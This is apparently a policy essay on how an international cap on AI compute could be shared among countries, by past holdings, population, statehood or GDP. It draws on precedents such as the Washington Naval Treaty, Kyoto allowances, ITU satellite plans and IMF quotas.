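The United States and the European Union are the closest match to High and Low in the reference table, since both are rich and the United States has about 24 times as much compute per person. Under Knight's reasoning, Americans would get more per person than Europeans, but not 24 times as much. In his example, High's lead shrinks from 2:1 to 3:2.

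Heavy users of compute also have a weaker claim to extra on the grounds that cutting back is hard. The high emitters Knight describes live in places where people need a car to get to work, and they formed their tastes decades ago, before most people understood climate change. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and most AI chips are less than a year old, so heavy users of AI have had less time to become dependent on it. Dependence can form quickly, though, and a company that has rebuilt its work around a model would suffer if it lost access.

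But that argument covers only existing use. If the cap rose from 100 units to 200, protecting every American chip now running would take 72 units, or 36% of the new total, but grandfathering would give the United States 144. In addition, many people who rely on those chips live abroad, and a location-based share would not require American companies to keep serving them.

Incumbents have a better case when they ask for compensation for their losses. Axel Gosseries argues that people who lose from a change deserve no compensation if they should have seen that the old arrangement was obviously illegitimate. He thinks high emitters should have seen this by 1995, and compares them to men who demand compensation from women when an employer ends discrimination. Knight replies that individuals rarely control their country's emissions, and that the men who lose most might still deserve help from the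 men who lose less.

Buying AI chips was lawful, and running them has left no lasting damage comparable to the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The climate argument that past emitters owe a debt therefore has no clear counterpart for AI. But some of the American lead exists because US export controls stopped other countries from buying the best chips, and governments that regard those controls as illegitimate will see that part of the lead as an unfair advantage.

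A libertarian defence, which Luc Bovens has developed furthest, treats the atmosphere like unclaimed land. Early users acquire rights to it so long as they leave "as much, and as good" for others. Knight objects that later generations find nothing left to claim. Without a cap, compute fits the land analogy fairly well because, shortages and export controls aside, an American data centre does not prevent India from building one. A cap would change that, because any permit one country held would be unavailable to the rest. Early buyers own their chips, but that alone does not entitle them to a share of a cap that did not exist when they bought them.

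Caney's complaint about basic needs is currently weaker for compute, because a country can feed and house its people without data centres and can buy AI services from abroad. The complaint will become stronger if models come to do much of the world's skilled work.

The realist defence carries over almost unchanged. It holds that countries should sign the deal because the largest holders will accept no other. Knight grants that this may justify signing but denies that it makes the terms fair, just as a shopkeeper may be right to pay protection money even though the extortion is wrong.

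### Building before the count

Once governments announce talks, a chip becomes worth more than the work it does, because it may also raise its country's future share. Let H be the world total at the count and C the cap that everyone expects. One more unit of compute then brings country i about this many extra permits:

C × (1 − s_i) / H

If the cap equals the current total, an extra unit of computing capacity gets India 0.99 of a unit of permits and the United States 0.28, because the American share is already so large. If everyone expects a cap twice as high, both figures double. Small holders therefore gain the most per chip, although the largest holders have more money to spend.

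Other governments would see the buildup and respond. If every country added 50% to its stock, their shares would stay the same, but the world would enter the treaty with 150 units of chips under a cap of 100. Governments would have to idle a third of the chips or raise the cap, and chip owners would lobby for a higher cap. Slow negotiations would make this worse, because a stock that triples in a year grows by almost 10% a month. The United States could also delay chip exports until after the count, which few other governments could do. If only serving compute counted towards the base, companies could report training as serving.

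A past base year, such as 2024, removes the incentive to add chips to gain a larger share, since countries can't change how many they had then. The base year has to fall before governments began to expect talks, but older data are poorer. Epoch AI's ownership figures have weaker coverage before 2023. Under the growth assumptions above, the 2024 stock would also be only 12% of the chips running in 2026.

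Averaging capacity over several years only partly reduces the influence of the last year. If governments averaged capacity over 2024, 2025 and 2026, the last year would carry 69% of the weight because so many of the chips arrived then. Averaging each country's yearly shares instead would give every year equal weight. China's share would be 11.4% under the first method and 13.7% under the second.

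Knight objects to single base years for a different reason. He argues that nothing morally important separates 364 days ago from 365 days ago. In his example, a cold country emits little in one unusually warm year and then receives too few rights. A small country would have the same complaint if its only large data centre opened in January, just after the base year ended, instead of in December.

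*A price on warming with a supply chain directed market* suggests a tougher remedy for carbon, which is to require permits for all emissions after some past year, such as 2010. A credible threat to charge for those emissions would discourage them before the market opens. For compute, governments could declare at the start of talks that chips installed after a given date will need permits but will not increase a country's share. This would deter companies only if they believed the talks would succeed.

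### The Washington Naval Treaty

The great naval powers tried a version of grandfathering in 1921–22. The United States and Japan were building large fleets, and Britain felt forced to match them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) and a fixed tonnage ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021).

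Hughes presented the ratio as a measurement. In the US State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he wrote that his government had "taken the existing naval strength as it stands", crediting each unfinished ship with the work already done. By that count, he wrote, Japan was nearer to 5 than 6.

Japan's delegates counted existing strength too and got 147 for Britain, 100 for the United States and 70.5 for Japan. Their navy also believed it needed 70% of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy thought much the same, so the American government insisted on 60%.

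The dispute over the battleship Mutsu shows how much the counting date mattered. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the ship as unfinished, but Japanese newspapers insisted that the navy had already commissioned it, according to the Australian Press Association's *The Naval Ratio*. Japan kept the Mutsu, and the final treaty also let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones. Governments would have the same argument over whether to count a data centre that has its chips installed but isn't yet connected to power.

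The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) lists the ships each country could keep at first and the tonnage limit for their eventual replacements.

| Country | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Replacement limit (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 3 |
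| France | 221,170 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 182,800 (metric) | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The ratio followed existing strength only roughly. Britain gave up a lead because it expected to come third in an unrestricted race. Japan's chief delegate, Kato Tomosaburo, accepted 60% over his own officers' protests, to protect Japan's finances and its relations with Washington. Because the count put Japan at a disadvantage, Japan had to receive something outside the formula in return, and Kato obtained a freeze on new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands.

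The treaty set no total limit on smaller warships, and Japan built them quickly. The trade magazine Marine Review (1922) reported that by June 1922 Japan had a programme of 140 vessels totalling more than 200,000 tons, compared with 52 American vessels totalling 116,000 tons. It warned that Japan would have a large advantage if the next conference again based shares on "existing strength". The magazine had identified the risk of base-year gaming within months of the signing, although Japan may have wanted the ships for their own sake.

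In 1929 Japan still wanted 70% of the American tonnage in large cruisers. Its ambassador in London sought 126,000 tons against 180,000 for the United States, according to a US State Department record of the discussions. By 1934 Tokyo wanted no ratio at all. The Press Association's *No Ratios* reported that Japan's ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, called for a common upper limit for all navies. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito gave formal notice that Japan would leave the treaty and described the end of the ratio system as basic policy.

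The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal fleets. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Rising militarism in Japan was a major reason, but the ratio also gave the treaty's opponents a grievance that was easy to explain.

### Kyoto's surplus allowances

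The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 shows what can go wrong when use changes after the base year. It gave each industrialised country with a target a stock of allowances, each permitting the emission of one tonne of greenhouse gases. To set the number of allowances, negotiators took a country's emissions in the base year, usually 1990, subtracted its agreed cut and multiplied by five to cover 2008 to 2012 (Point Carbon, *Carry-over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2*, 2012). For example, a country that emitted 100,000 tonnes in 1990 and agreed to a 10% cut would have received 450,000 allowances.

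Russia and Ukraine promised only to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. Their economies had already collapsed with the Soviet Union, and Russian emissions in 2007 were 34% below 1990, according to FIIA (2017), the Finnish foreign-policy institute. Point Carbon estimated that Russia would finish the period with 5.9 billion spare allowances and Ukraine with 2.6 billion. The surplus across all participants came to 13.1 billion, more than 1,100 times the 11.5 million that countries with a shortfall needed.

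Negotiators could have foreseen this. Victor, Nakicenovic and Victor (2001), in *The Kyoto Protocol Emission Allocations*, found a Russian and Ukrainian surplus in all six of their scenarios and valued it at $22 billion to $170 billion in the central scenario. They also report that Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania chose pre-1990 base years, when their emissions were 15–17% higher. That choice changed Eastern Europe's combined target from a 7% cut to a 3.3% increase.

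Most of the expected money never came, because there were many spare allowances and few buyers. Prices fell from as much as €15 to less than €2 by mid-2012. But the surplus made the treaty's results look better. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that participants beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year and attributed 2.2 billion of that to these unearned allowances.

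Taking the surplus back proved difficult. Russians had lived through the collapse that produced it, and FIIA reports that this hardship helped make them feel entitled to growth. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan objected strongly when governments restricted new surpluses at Doha in 2012, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs*. The same group's *Empty targets* (2019) reports that some 14.1 billion allowances from the first period were still available that year.

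World compute is growing, so a collapse on the Soviet scale is unlikely, but a country could still end up with spare permits if its compute grew more slowly than everyone else's. China is the obvious example. With a 2024 base year, it would have 7.6 units more than it could use in 2026, or 3.8 million H100-equivalents under a 50-million cap. It might then demand the right to import enough chips to use its spare permits, which would turn a dispute about shares into one about American export controls.

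### Who gains and who loses

The United States is the only place in the reference table whose share of compute exceeds both its share of population and its share of world output. China counts as an incumbent, but its 10% share of compute is well below its 17% of population and nearly 17% of output, so it has less reason to defend grandfathering than its rank suggests. The European Union has 18% of world output at market rates but would receive only 4% of the permits. Some smaller hosts, such as Malaysia, could do well under a location rule because foreign companies have built so much computing capacity there.

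The share Saudi Arabia and the UAE receive would depend mostly on the base year. A 2026 count gives them 1%, above their 0.6% of world population but below their 1.6% of world output. They have money and large projects under way, so they would push for a later base year or for partial credit for unfinished sites, as Hughes allowed for ships. A 2024 base year would leave them with a quarter of a percent, even though they have already paid for much more capacity than that.

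India would lose under every base year in the table. It has 17.8% of the world's people but would receive between 0.5% and 1.7% of the permits. To raise its share of permits even to 3.5%, its share of world output, India would have to increase its compute more than tenfold in one year while the world total tripled. Under a location rule, the quickest way to do that would be to persuade American companies to build their next data centres in India before the count.

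## What if every person counts equally?

A division by population would remove the race to build data centres before the count, because chips would have no effect on a country's share. If P_i is the population of country i, its national share under equal per-capita allocation is:

s_i = P_i / (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n)

| Country or region | Compute today | Per-capita share | Change in units | Per-capita share as a multiple of compute today |
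|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2 | −67.8 | 0.06 |
| China | 10 | 17.2 | +7.2 | 1.7 |
| European Union | 4 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 1.4 |
| India | 1 | 17.8 | +16.8 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 15.5 | +15.4 | 155 |
| Rest of the world | 11.9 | 39.2 | +27.3 | 3.3 |

Under a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents, the United States would get 2.1 million permits for its 36 million H100-equivalents of chips, a cut of 94%. At $30,000 per H100, it would have about $1 trillion of chips without permits to run them. India would get 8.9 million permits, compared with 500,000 under grandfathering, and sub-Saharan Africa would get almost 7.8 million, compared with 50,000.

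Every country would have one permit for about every 164 people, which gives each person roughly an hour a week on one H100. Under grandfathering, the average American would have about 18 hours a week, the average Indian 3 hours a year and the average person in sub-Saharan Africa about 20 minutes a year. An hour a week is a lot of chatbot use. In that time, an H100 could answer about 4,400 of Bornstein and Bedi's 750-token queries at full speed, or more than 400 at a tenth of that speed. Disputes would be over heavier uses, such as agents that work all day.

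At first, the permits and the chips would be in different places. If neither could move, only about 32 of the world's 100 units could run on the first day. The United States would need a cap 17 times today's total to run all its present chips on a per-capita share. At one doubling a year, reaching that cap would take just over four years. Climate negotiators faced a similar gap, so many proposals for equal shares phase them in.

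### Equal claims to the atmosphere

Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, made the best-known case for equal shares in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). The World Resources Institute, an American research group, had ranked India and China among the countries most responsible for warming. Agarwal and Narain replied that oceans and forests absorb a large part of the gases people emit, and that no country owns this capacity. They divided it among countries by population and counted only what each country emitted above its share. By this measure, India and China were responsible for almost none of the excess. Agarwal and Narain also refused to treat methane from a subsistence farmer's rice field as equivalent to carbon dioxide from a rich family's car.

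The Global Commons Institute (GCI), a campaign group in London, described the choice as "unequal rights-by-income versus equal-rights-per-capita". It objected to economists valuing climate damage in dollars at market exchange rates, because this made harm to people in poor countries count for less.

These proposals rest on the premise that nobody made the atmosphere and nobody was born with a better claim to it than anyone else. On this view, if people must limit their use of it, they should start from equal shares, and anyone who wants more has to give a reason.

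### Equal claims to compute

Chips are different, because companies designed, manufactured and paid for them. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that compute can still be treated as a commons. It defines a common-pool resource as one that is hard to keep people out of and that leaves less for others when someone uses it. Compute meets the second condition, since two people can't use the same chip for different jobs at the same time. It mostly fails the first, because a cloud company can exclude a customer by closing their account.

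But a cap would divide the right to run chips, and no company created that right. A permit has value only because governments have promised to limit the total. India would give up the freedom to build as much as it liked, just as the United States would, and Indians could reasonably ask why grandfathering should give each of them only about a three-hundredth of what an American gets. If the cap is meant to limit dangers that reach everyone, there is a further reason for equality, because people who all bear the remaining risk have a claim to the benefits of the AI that governments still allow.

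Incumbents can answer that permits would be worthless without the chips and models that their companies built. Garrido-Merchán's own framework partly supports them. He uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's list of principles that long-lived commons tend to follow, including that what members take should fit what they contribute. He considers a commons unstable if members can take without contributing. A per-capita rule would give large shares to countries that had contributed no hardware, although they would have contributed their restraint.

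One approach separates the return on a chip from the extra value that scarcity creates. A binding cap would push the price of AI services above the cost of chips, power and staff. The chip's owner has a good claim to recover those costs and make a normal profit. Any surplus beyond that comes from the agreement, so the argument for sharing it equally is much stronger. On this view, American companies would keep their chips but have to pay other countries for many of the permits to run them.

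Americans could also point out that many of their chips already serve foreigners. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter in a 2025 report on digital progress, estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing. The 72 units in the United States therefore overstate what Americans use. But little of this trade reaches poor countries. High-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, upper-middle-income countries 14%, lower-middle-income countries 2% and low-income countries almost nothing.

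Caney, who criticises grandfathering, also objects to equal per-capita emissions. He thinks it is a mistake to divide up one good in isolation, because people care about what the good does for them and some already have far more of everything else. An hour of H100 time matters more to a patient with no doctor than to one with a good hospital nearby. His objection is a reason to give the poor more than an equal share, and it doesn't support the United States' claim to 72 units.

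The argument that each person has an equal claim applies less directly to compute than to the atmosphere, because part of a permit's value depends on other people's investment. The argument still puts the burden of proof on a country that wants a share of permits seventeen times its share of the world's population.

### Whom to count, and when

The choice of year matters far less than under grandfathering. In the earlier calculation, moving the base year from 2024 to 2028 multiplied the Gulf states' share by about sixteen. Over four years, sub-Saharan Africa's share of world population rises by only about 7%, from 15.5 units to about 16.5.

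If governments fixed shares at 2025 populations, sub-Saharan Africans in 2050 would have almost 30% less compute per person than the world average. United Nations projections put the region at about 22% of the world's people by then, and China at about 13%. India Environment Portal's *Sharing the air* reports a similar problem with emissions. It cites an expert who doubted that rich and poor countries would reach equal emissions per person even in the 22nd century, partly because developing countries' populations were growing.

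Annual updates would solve this, but critics of per-capita emission rights worried that such rights would reward high birth rates. The philosopher Peter Singer, who defended equal shares in *One World* (2002), suggested using a forecast of each country's population at a future date. Countries with young populations would then get credit for growth that was already expected, and no government could gain by encouraging more. For compute, the worry is slight at present because one more resident would bring a country permits for only about $180 worth of chips.

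Allocating permits by population may give governments a reason to inflate their censuses. An overcount of 1% in India would give it about 89,000 extra permits. Some populations are also hard to check. The Democratic Republic of Congo went four decades without a census after 1984, and India's 2021 census was postponed to 2027. Governments could avoid some disputes by using United Nations estimates, but these depend heavily on national censuses.

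Another option is to count only adults, as the British researcher Michael Grubb proposed for emission permits. About half of sub-Saharan Africa's people are under 18, compared with roughly 30% worldwide, so an adult count would cut the region's share from 15.5 units to about 11. It would raise the American share from 4.2 to about 4.7. Children may use less compute than adults, but their schools and clinics could use a lot, and the argument that everyone has an equal claim doesn't justify leaving children out.

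Migrants could also be counted either where they live or where they are citizens. Foreigners make up about nine-tenths of the UAE's residents and a large minority of Saudi Arabia's. Counting citizens instead of residents would roughly halve the two countries' combined share and give most of the difference to countries such as India and Pakistan. If the permits are meant to provide services where people live, it is better to count residents.

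The ethical argument is that people hold the entitlement, but a treaty would probably give the permits to governments. Radio spectrum already works this way. Governments ratify the treaties of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, and those treaties protect the rights of national administrations. Under such a treaty on AI inference, a government could collect permits for 50 million citizens and use them all for its army or police.

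Governments could instead credit each person with an hour a week, to spend with any AI provider. This would follow the argument more faithfully, but many people would have no way to spend the hour. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites ITU figures that put internet access at 27% in low-income countries and 37% in Africa, compared with 67% worldwide. As a compromise, governments could hold the permits on condition that they publish how they use them and reserve some for public services. Enforcing this condition would mean inspecting how a state treats its own citizens, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

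### Permits without data centres

A country needs buildings, power and chips to use a permit at home, and the countries with the most to gain have the least of these. According to the World Bank, high-income countries had 77% of the capacity of co-location data centres, which rent space to several companies, in June 2025. Upper-middle-income countries had 18%, lower-middle-income countries, including India, had 5%, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%. The United States has about 200 times as many secure internet servers per person as a typical middle-income country and 20,000 times as many as low-income countries. These figures cover ordinary computing as well as AI, and the World Bank calls its comparison only indicative.

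India would need 5.3 gigawatts of AI data centres, at about 300 megawatts a unit, to use its full share of today's total. The Indian projects on Europe 2031's list, which companies have already announced, come to 5 gigawatts, so completing them would nearly be enough if the cap hadn't grown in the meantime. Sub-Saharan Africa would need about 4.7 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 30 megawatts assumed in the reference table. That is slightly less than the 5 gigawatts Anthropic expects a single frontier training site to need in 2028, but the region would have to supply it in countries where many homes have no electricity. The chips alone would cost about $230 billion, or about 11% of the region's yearly output.

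Building local data centres might be unwise even for countries that could afford it. The World Bank advises governments to weigh the costs first, because a data centre needs cheap, reliable power and plenty of local customers, and can strain the grid. Even rich countries such as Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have at times paused new construction because of that strain.

However, a country doesn't have to use its permits at home. Ethiopia could assign some of its permits to a data centre in Norway, which would use them to serve Ethiopian hospitals or schools over the internet. Most organisations already rent computing power, and the World Bank describes compute as highly tradable across borders. Distance is mainly a problem for uses that need an instant response, such as live speech recognition and robot control. Ethiopia could also lease permits to foreign companies.

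The attribution rule determines how much paperwork this takes. If governments count compute in the country where the chip is located, the treaty must let Ethiopia's permits cover chips in Norway. If they count it in the user's country, Ethiopia doesn't need to transfer any permits. The second rule fits equal per-capita allocation better. American data centres could keep running, but most of their output would have to go to people abroad, and somebody would have to pay for it.

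A country that uses its permits abroad depends on the host country. A government that ran its tax office on chips in Virginia, for example, would rely on American law and goodwill, whatever permits it held. But the permits would give it some bargaining power, which it lacks when it only buys cloud services.

Some permits would probably go unused. Governments that wanted the cap for safety might welcome this, since less AI would run than the treaty allowed. But companies with idle chips would press for the right to use the leftover permits.

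### One share per state

Governments could also give every state an equal share, s_i = 1/n. With the 193 members of the United Nations, each state would get about 0.52 units, or 259,000 permits under a cap of 50 million. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have 26 permits per resident, while India would have one for every 5,600 residents. India would receive half of what it holds today. Sub-Saharan Africa's 48 states would get about 25 units in total, and the EU's 27 members would get 14.

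The ITU runs a scheme of this type for satellites. A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, stays over the same point on the ground. Satellites that use the same frequencies must be spaced apart to avoid interference, so good positions are limited. For most frequencies, the ITU gives priority to whoever files first. Developing countries feared that richer ones would claim the best positions before they could afford a satellite, so they pressed for positions to be reserved.

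A conference in 1988 adopted the resulting plan, known as Appendix 30B of the Radio Regulations. Each national allotment contains an orbital position, 800 megahertz of bandwidth and a service area limited to the country's own territory (ITU, 2023). India and Monaco each have one allotment, although a few states with large or scattered territories have several.

Few countries have used their allotments. The ITU's 2023 tables mark 9 of about 234 allotments as converted into actual frequency assignments in the lower frequency band and 15 in the upper band, or roughly 4% and 6%. All of these belong to ten countries: Bulgaria, France, Israel, Mexico, Monaco, Norway, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the United States. Mexico is the only one in the Global South. The other countries may still have satellite service, because they can use other frequencies or buy capacity from foreign operators. *Effective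 space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, by Foggia and Mendas, two engineers at the satellite operator Eutelsat, contradicts the ITU's tables by stating that many countries have converted their allotments.

Other users moved in around the reserved positions. Rwanda and South Africa's *Proposal for the work of the conference* (2023) blames a 2007 conference that removed most restrictions on "additional systems", which are satellites outside the national allotments. Before that conference there were nine such networks. Between 2009 and August 2022 governments filed 581 requests under the plan, of which 556 were for additional systems, only 18 were to convert an allotment, and seven were from new members that wanted an allotment. France filed 132 requests, more than any other country. Rwanda and South Africa call this "warehousing" of positions and complain that a country that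 wants to modernise its allotment must queue behind these filings. Sudan applied to convert its allotment in 2011 and Mongolia in 2013, but both filings were later cancelled.

Some allotments also deteriorated because governments neglected them. The plan's target is a signal at least 21 decibels stronger than the interference, or about 126 times as strong. Most allotments were still near or above that level in 2023, but in the upper band Malawi's figure was −9 decibels, meaning interference would be about eight times as strong as the signal. Ethiopia, Burundi and Zimbabwe also fell far below the target. The ITU attributes these losses to "implicit agreement", a procedure that treated a government's failure to object as consent.

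The plan also assumes ground antennas 2.7 or 5.5 metres across, much larger than those in common use, and ITU described some of its technical parameters as obsolete in 2025. Seven members, including Eritrea and Estonia, still had no allotment that year, mostly because they had joined after 1988. A compute treaty that defined permits by a 2026 chip and a 2026 list of members would run into both problems.

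In 2023 governments changed the consent rule. As ITU explains, any loss of quality beyond a set tolerance now needs the affected country's explicit agreement. Holders of unused compute permits would need the same protection from the start, because a small ministry can easily miss a deadline that a cloud company's lawyers are tracking.

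## What if shares follow the size of economies?

Fewer permits would sit unused if governments divided the cap by economic output, because larger economies generally have more money for data centres and more work for AI to do. Let Y_i be the gross domestic product (GDP) of country i, the value of everything it produces in a year. Under GDP-weighted allocation, its national share is:

s_i = Y_i / (Y_1 + Y_2 + … + Y_n)

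Governments could also mix output with population, P_i:

s_i = (Y_i^a × P_i^(1−a)) / (the sum of Y^a × P^(1−a) over all countries)

The exponent a, which runs from 0 to 1, sets how strongly permits per person rise with income per person. At a = 0, every country gets the same number of permits per person, and at a = 1, permits are proportional to GDP. If one country has four times the income per person of another, it gets twice as many permits per person at a = ½ and four times as many at a = 1.

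| Country or region | Compute today | GDP, market rates (a = 1) | GDP, PPP (a = 1) | Mixed, market rates (a = ½) | Mixed, PPP (a = ½) | Population (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 26.1 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| China | 10 | 16.6 | 19.7 | 19.4 | 19.6 | 17.2 |
| European Union | 4 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
| India | 1 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 13.1 | 17.8 |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE | 1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
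| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 15.5 |
| Rest of the world | 11.9 | 32.4 | 37.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 39.2 |

Under a cap of 50 million H100-equivalents, dividing permits purely by economic size at market exchange rates would give the United States 13 million permits for its 36 million H100-equivalents of chips. This is a 64% cut, compared with 94% under equal per-capita shares. If neither permits nor chips could move between countries, about 54 of the world's 100 units could run on the first day, up from 32.

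Under the mixed formula, countries with different incomes per person get a larger share if they are counted as one. At market rates and a = ½, India and the two Gulf states would get 10.2 units if counted separately and 11.0 if counted together. The table treats the rest of the world as one country, so the mixed figures are too high for the rest of the world and slightly too low for the other countries. A simple average of each country's output share and population share avoids this problem, and would give the United States 15.2 units and India 10.7.

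### Market rates or purchasing power?

Switching from market exchange rates to PPP would reduce the United States' share by 11.3 units and make China's the largest. China would gain 3.1 units, or about 1.55 million permits, increasing its share by almost a fifth. India would gain 5 units, or 2.5 million permits, making its share 2.4 times as large.

In its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives world output in 2025 as $118 trillion at market rates and $210 trillion at PPP. A country's share therefore rises under PPP only if the adjustment increases its own output by more than 78%. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025), in *A Challenging Imperative*, explain that market rates undervalue services that poor countries don't trade, because wages there are low. A haircut in Delhi, for example, adds much less to GDP at market rates than the same haircut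 in Denver.

If output is used to estimate how much work AI could do, PPP is the better measure, because a call-centre worker in Manila may handle as many calls as one in Manchester. But chips cost roughly the same everywhere, so market exchange rates are a better guide to which countries could afford to use their permits.

Market rates also move for reasons unrelated to work. If the yuan rose 10% against every other currency, China's share would rise from 16.6 to 18.0 units, giving it about 680,000 more permits. PPP figures are steadier, but they depend on international price surveys, and statisticians have to extrapolate between surveys.

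### Why use output at all?

The main argument is that a large economy has more tasks that AI could take on. A country that already pays for a lot of accounting, software and design can use more serving compute than one that pays for little. GDP is only a rough guide to how much work AI could do in a country. According to the IMF's growth tables, Ireland's economy shrank by 2.5% in 2023 and grew by 12.3% in 2025. These swings happened largely because foreign companies book profits there, and the amount of work Irish people did in 2025 didn't rise by 12.3%. GDP also leaves out work nobody can pay for, such as treating patients in a district that has no doctor.

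GDP data are better than compute data. The IMF covers 197 economies, while only two of the compute figures in the reference table are direct national estimates. Still, GDP revisions can be large. The country notes in the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) report that Nigeria's new accounts, which cover more of the digital and informal economy, raised its 2019 GDP by 40.8%. A country with 100,000 permits would gain almost 41,000 from a revision of that size. The IMF publishes no recent figures for Syria or Eritrea, so a treaty would need another way to set their shares.

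The rule could also be a compromise between incumbents and advocates of equal shares. At market rates, the United States would get 26 units, between the 72 it has now and the 4 it would get by population. India and sub-Saharan Africa would also get shares in between, though much closer to what they have now. But the European Union would get 18 units, more than three times what it would receive under either of the other rules, so it has the clearest reason to support this one.

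The strongest moral objection to dividing permits by economic output is that people who are already rich would get the most. At market exchange rates, the United States would have one permit for every 26 residents, India one for every 830 and sub-Saharan Africa one for every 1,400. Measuring output at purchasing power parity (PPP) instead would reduce the average American's share from 32 times the average Indian's to about seven times.

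### When compute raises GDP

The rule could also create a feedback loop. If compute raises a country's output, the country gets a larger share at the next revision, and the extra compute raises its output again.

Suppose countries A and B have equal populations, and A would produce twice as much as B if both had the same compute. Let e measure how strongly output responds to compute, so that doubling a country's compute multiplies its output by 2^e. At e = 0.3, that is a rise of 23%. The two countries start with equal compute, so the first division by GDP gives A two-thirds of the permits. If r is the ratio of A's output to B's at one division, the ratio at the next is:

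next r = 2 × r^e

| Response of output to compute | A's share at first division | After one revision | After two | After three | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.01 | 66.7% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| e = 0.3 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| e = 0.7 | 66.7% | 76.5% | 82.0% | 85.3% | 91.0% |
| e = 1 | 66.7% | 80.0% | 88.9% | 94.1% | 100% |

If e is below 1, each revision adds less to A's share than the one before, and the share levels off. If e is 1 or more, A ends up with the whole cap.

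The effect is probably tiny today. In a competitive economy, e roughly equals the fraction of income that goes to compute, and AI companies' capital spending of nearly $1 trillion a year is less than 1% of world output. The effect would grow if AI came to do much of the world's work, which is when the division of a cap would matter most. At a meeting in Bangkok in October 2026, officials on the IMF's steering committee concluded that rapid progress in AI was increasing the risk of divergence, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

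Giving population some weight weakens the loop considerably. With a = ½ and e = 0.7, A's share of permits would settle at 63% instead of 91%. For the United States, the loop would initially run in the opposite direction, because its compute would fall from 72 units to 26.

### Fast-growing economies

Even if compute had no effect on growth, a fixed share would disadvantage fast-growing countries. The IMF expects Vietnam's economy to grow 7.1% in 2026. It puts India's growth at 7.6% in 2025, above the rounded 6.5% in the reference table, and expects 6.5% in 2026.

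If a country starts with 1% of world output and grows at 7% a year while the world grows at 3%, its share after t years is 1% × (1.07/1.03)^t. The table shows its permits under a constant cap of 50 million.

| Year | Share of world output | Permits, fixed share | Permits, share revised every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 1.21% | 500,000 | 605,000 |
| 10 | 1.46% | 500,000 | 732,000 |
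| 20 | 2.14% | 500,000 | 1,071,000 |

After ten years with a fixed share, the country would have 32% less compute per dollar of output than the world average. If shares were revised every five years, the shortfall would reach 17% just before each revision and then disappear.

Real statistics would make the shortfall larger because they arrive late. The data in the IMF's September 2025 quota update ended in 2023 (IMF 2025), and the quota formula averages GDP over three years, so the midpoint of the GDP data was about three years old when the update came out. With that delay, the shortfall would be 11% just after a revision and 26% just before the next. Annual revisions would reduce it, but companies that plan data centres years ahead would find it harder to know how many permits they could count on.

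Revisions alone would take decades to bring India to an equal per-capita share. If India's economy grew 6.5% a year and the world's grew 3%, India's share of world output would match its present share of population in about 49 years at market rates, or 22 years at PPP. The United States and the European Union would have a reason to delay revisions, because at the growth rates in the reference table, the American share would fall from 26.1 to 23.7 units in ten years and the European Union's from 18.0 to 15.5.

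### The IMF's quota formula

Such delays have already happened at the IMF. Each member has a quota, which sets how much money it must provide, guides how much it can borrow and determines most of its votes. Members agreed on the current formula in 2008, and Colodenco and colleagues set it out:

calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is a country's share of the world total. GDP is a weighted average, 60% at market rates and 40% at PPP. This average would give the United States 21.6 units in the reference table, China 17.8 and India 5.5. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and large fluctuations are a sign that it may need a loan. Reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and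 similar assets.

The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, narrows the gap between large and small members, so a country that scores 100 times as high as another gets a share only about 79 times as large. The IMF then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Member or group | Calculated share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 14.61% | 6.40% |
| United States | 14.78% | 17.43% |
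| Euro area and UK | 22.07% | 26.48% |
| Japan | 4.34% | 6.47% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2.72% | 3.53% |

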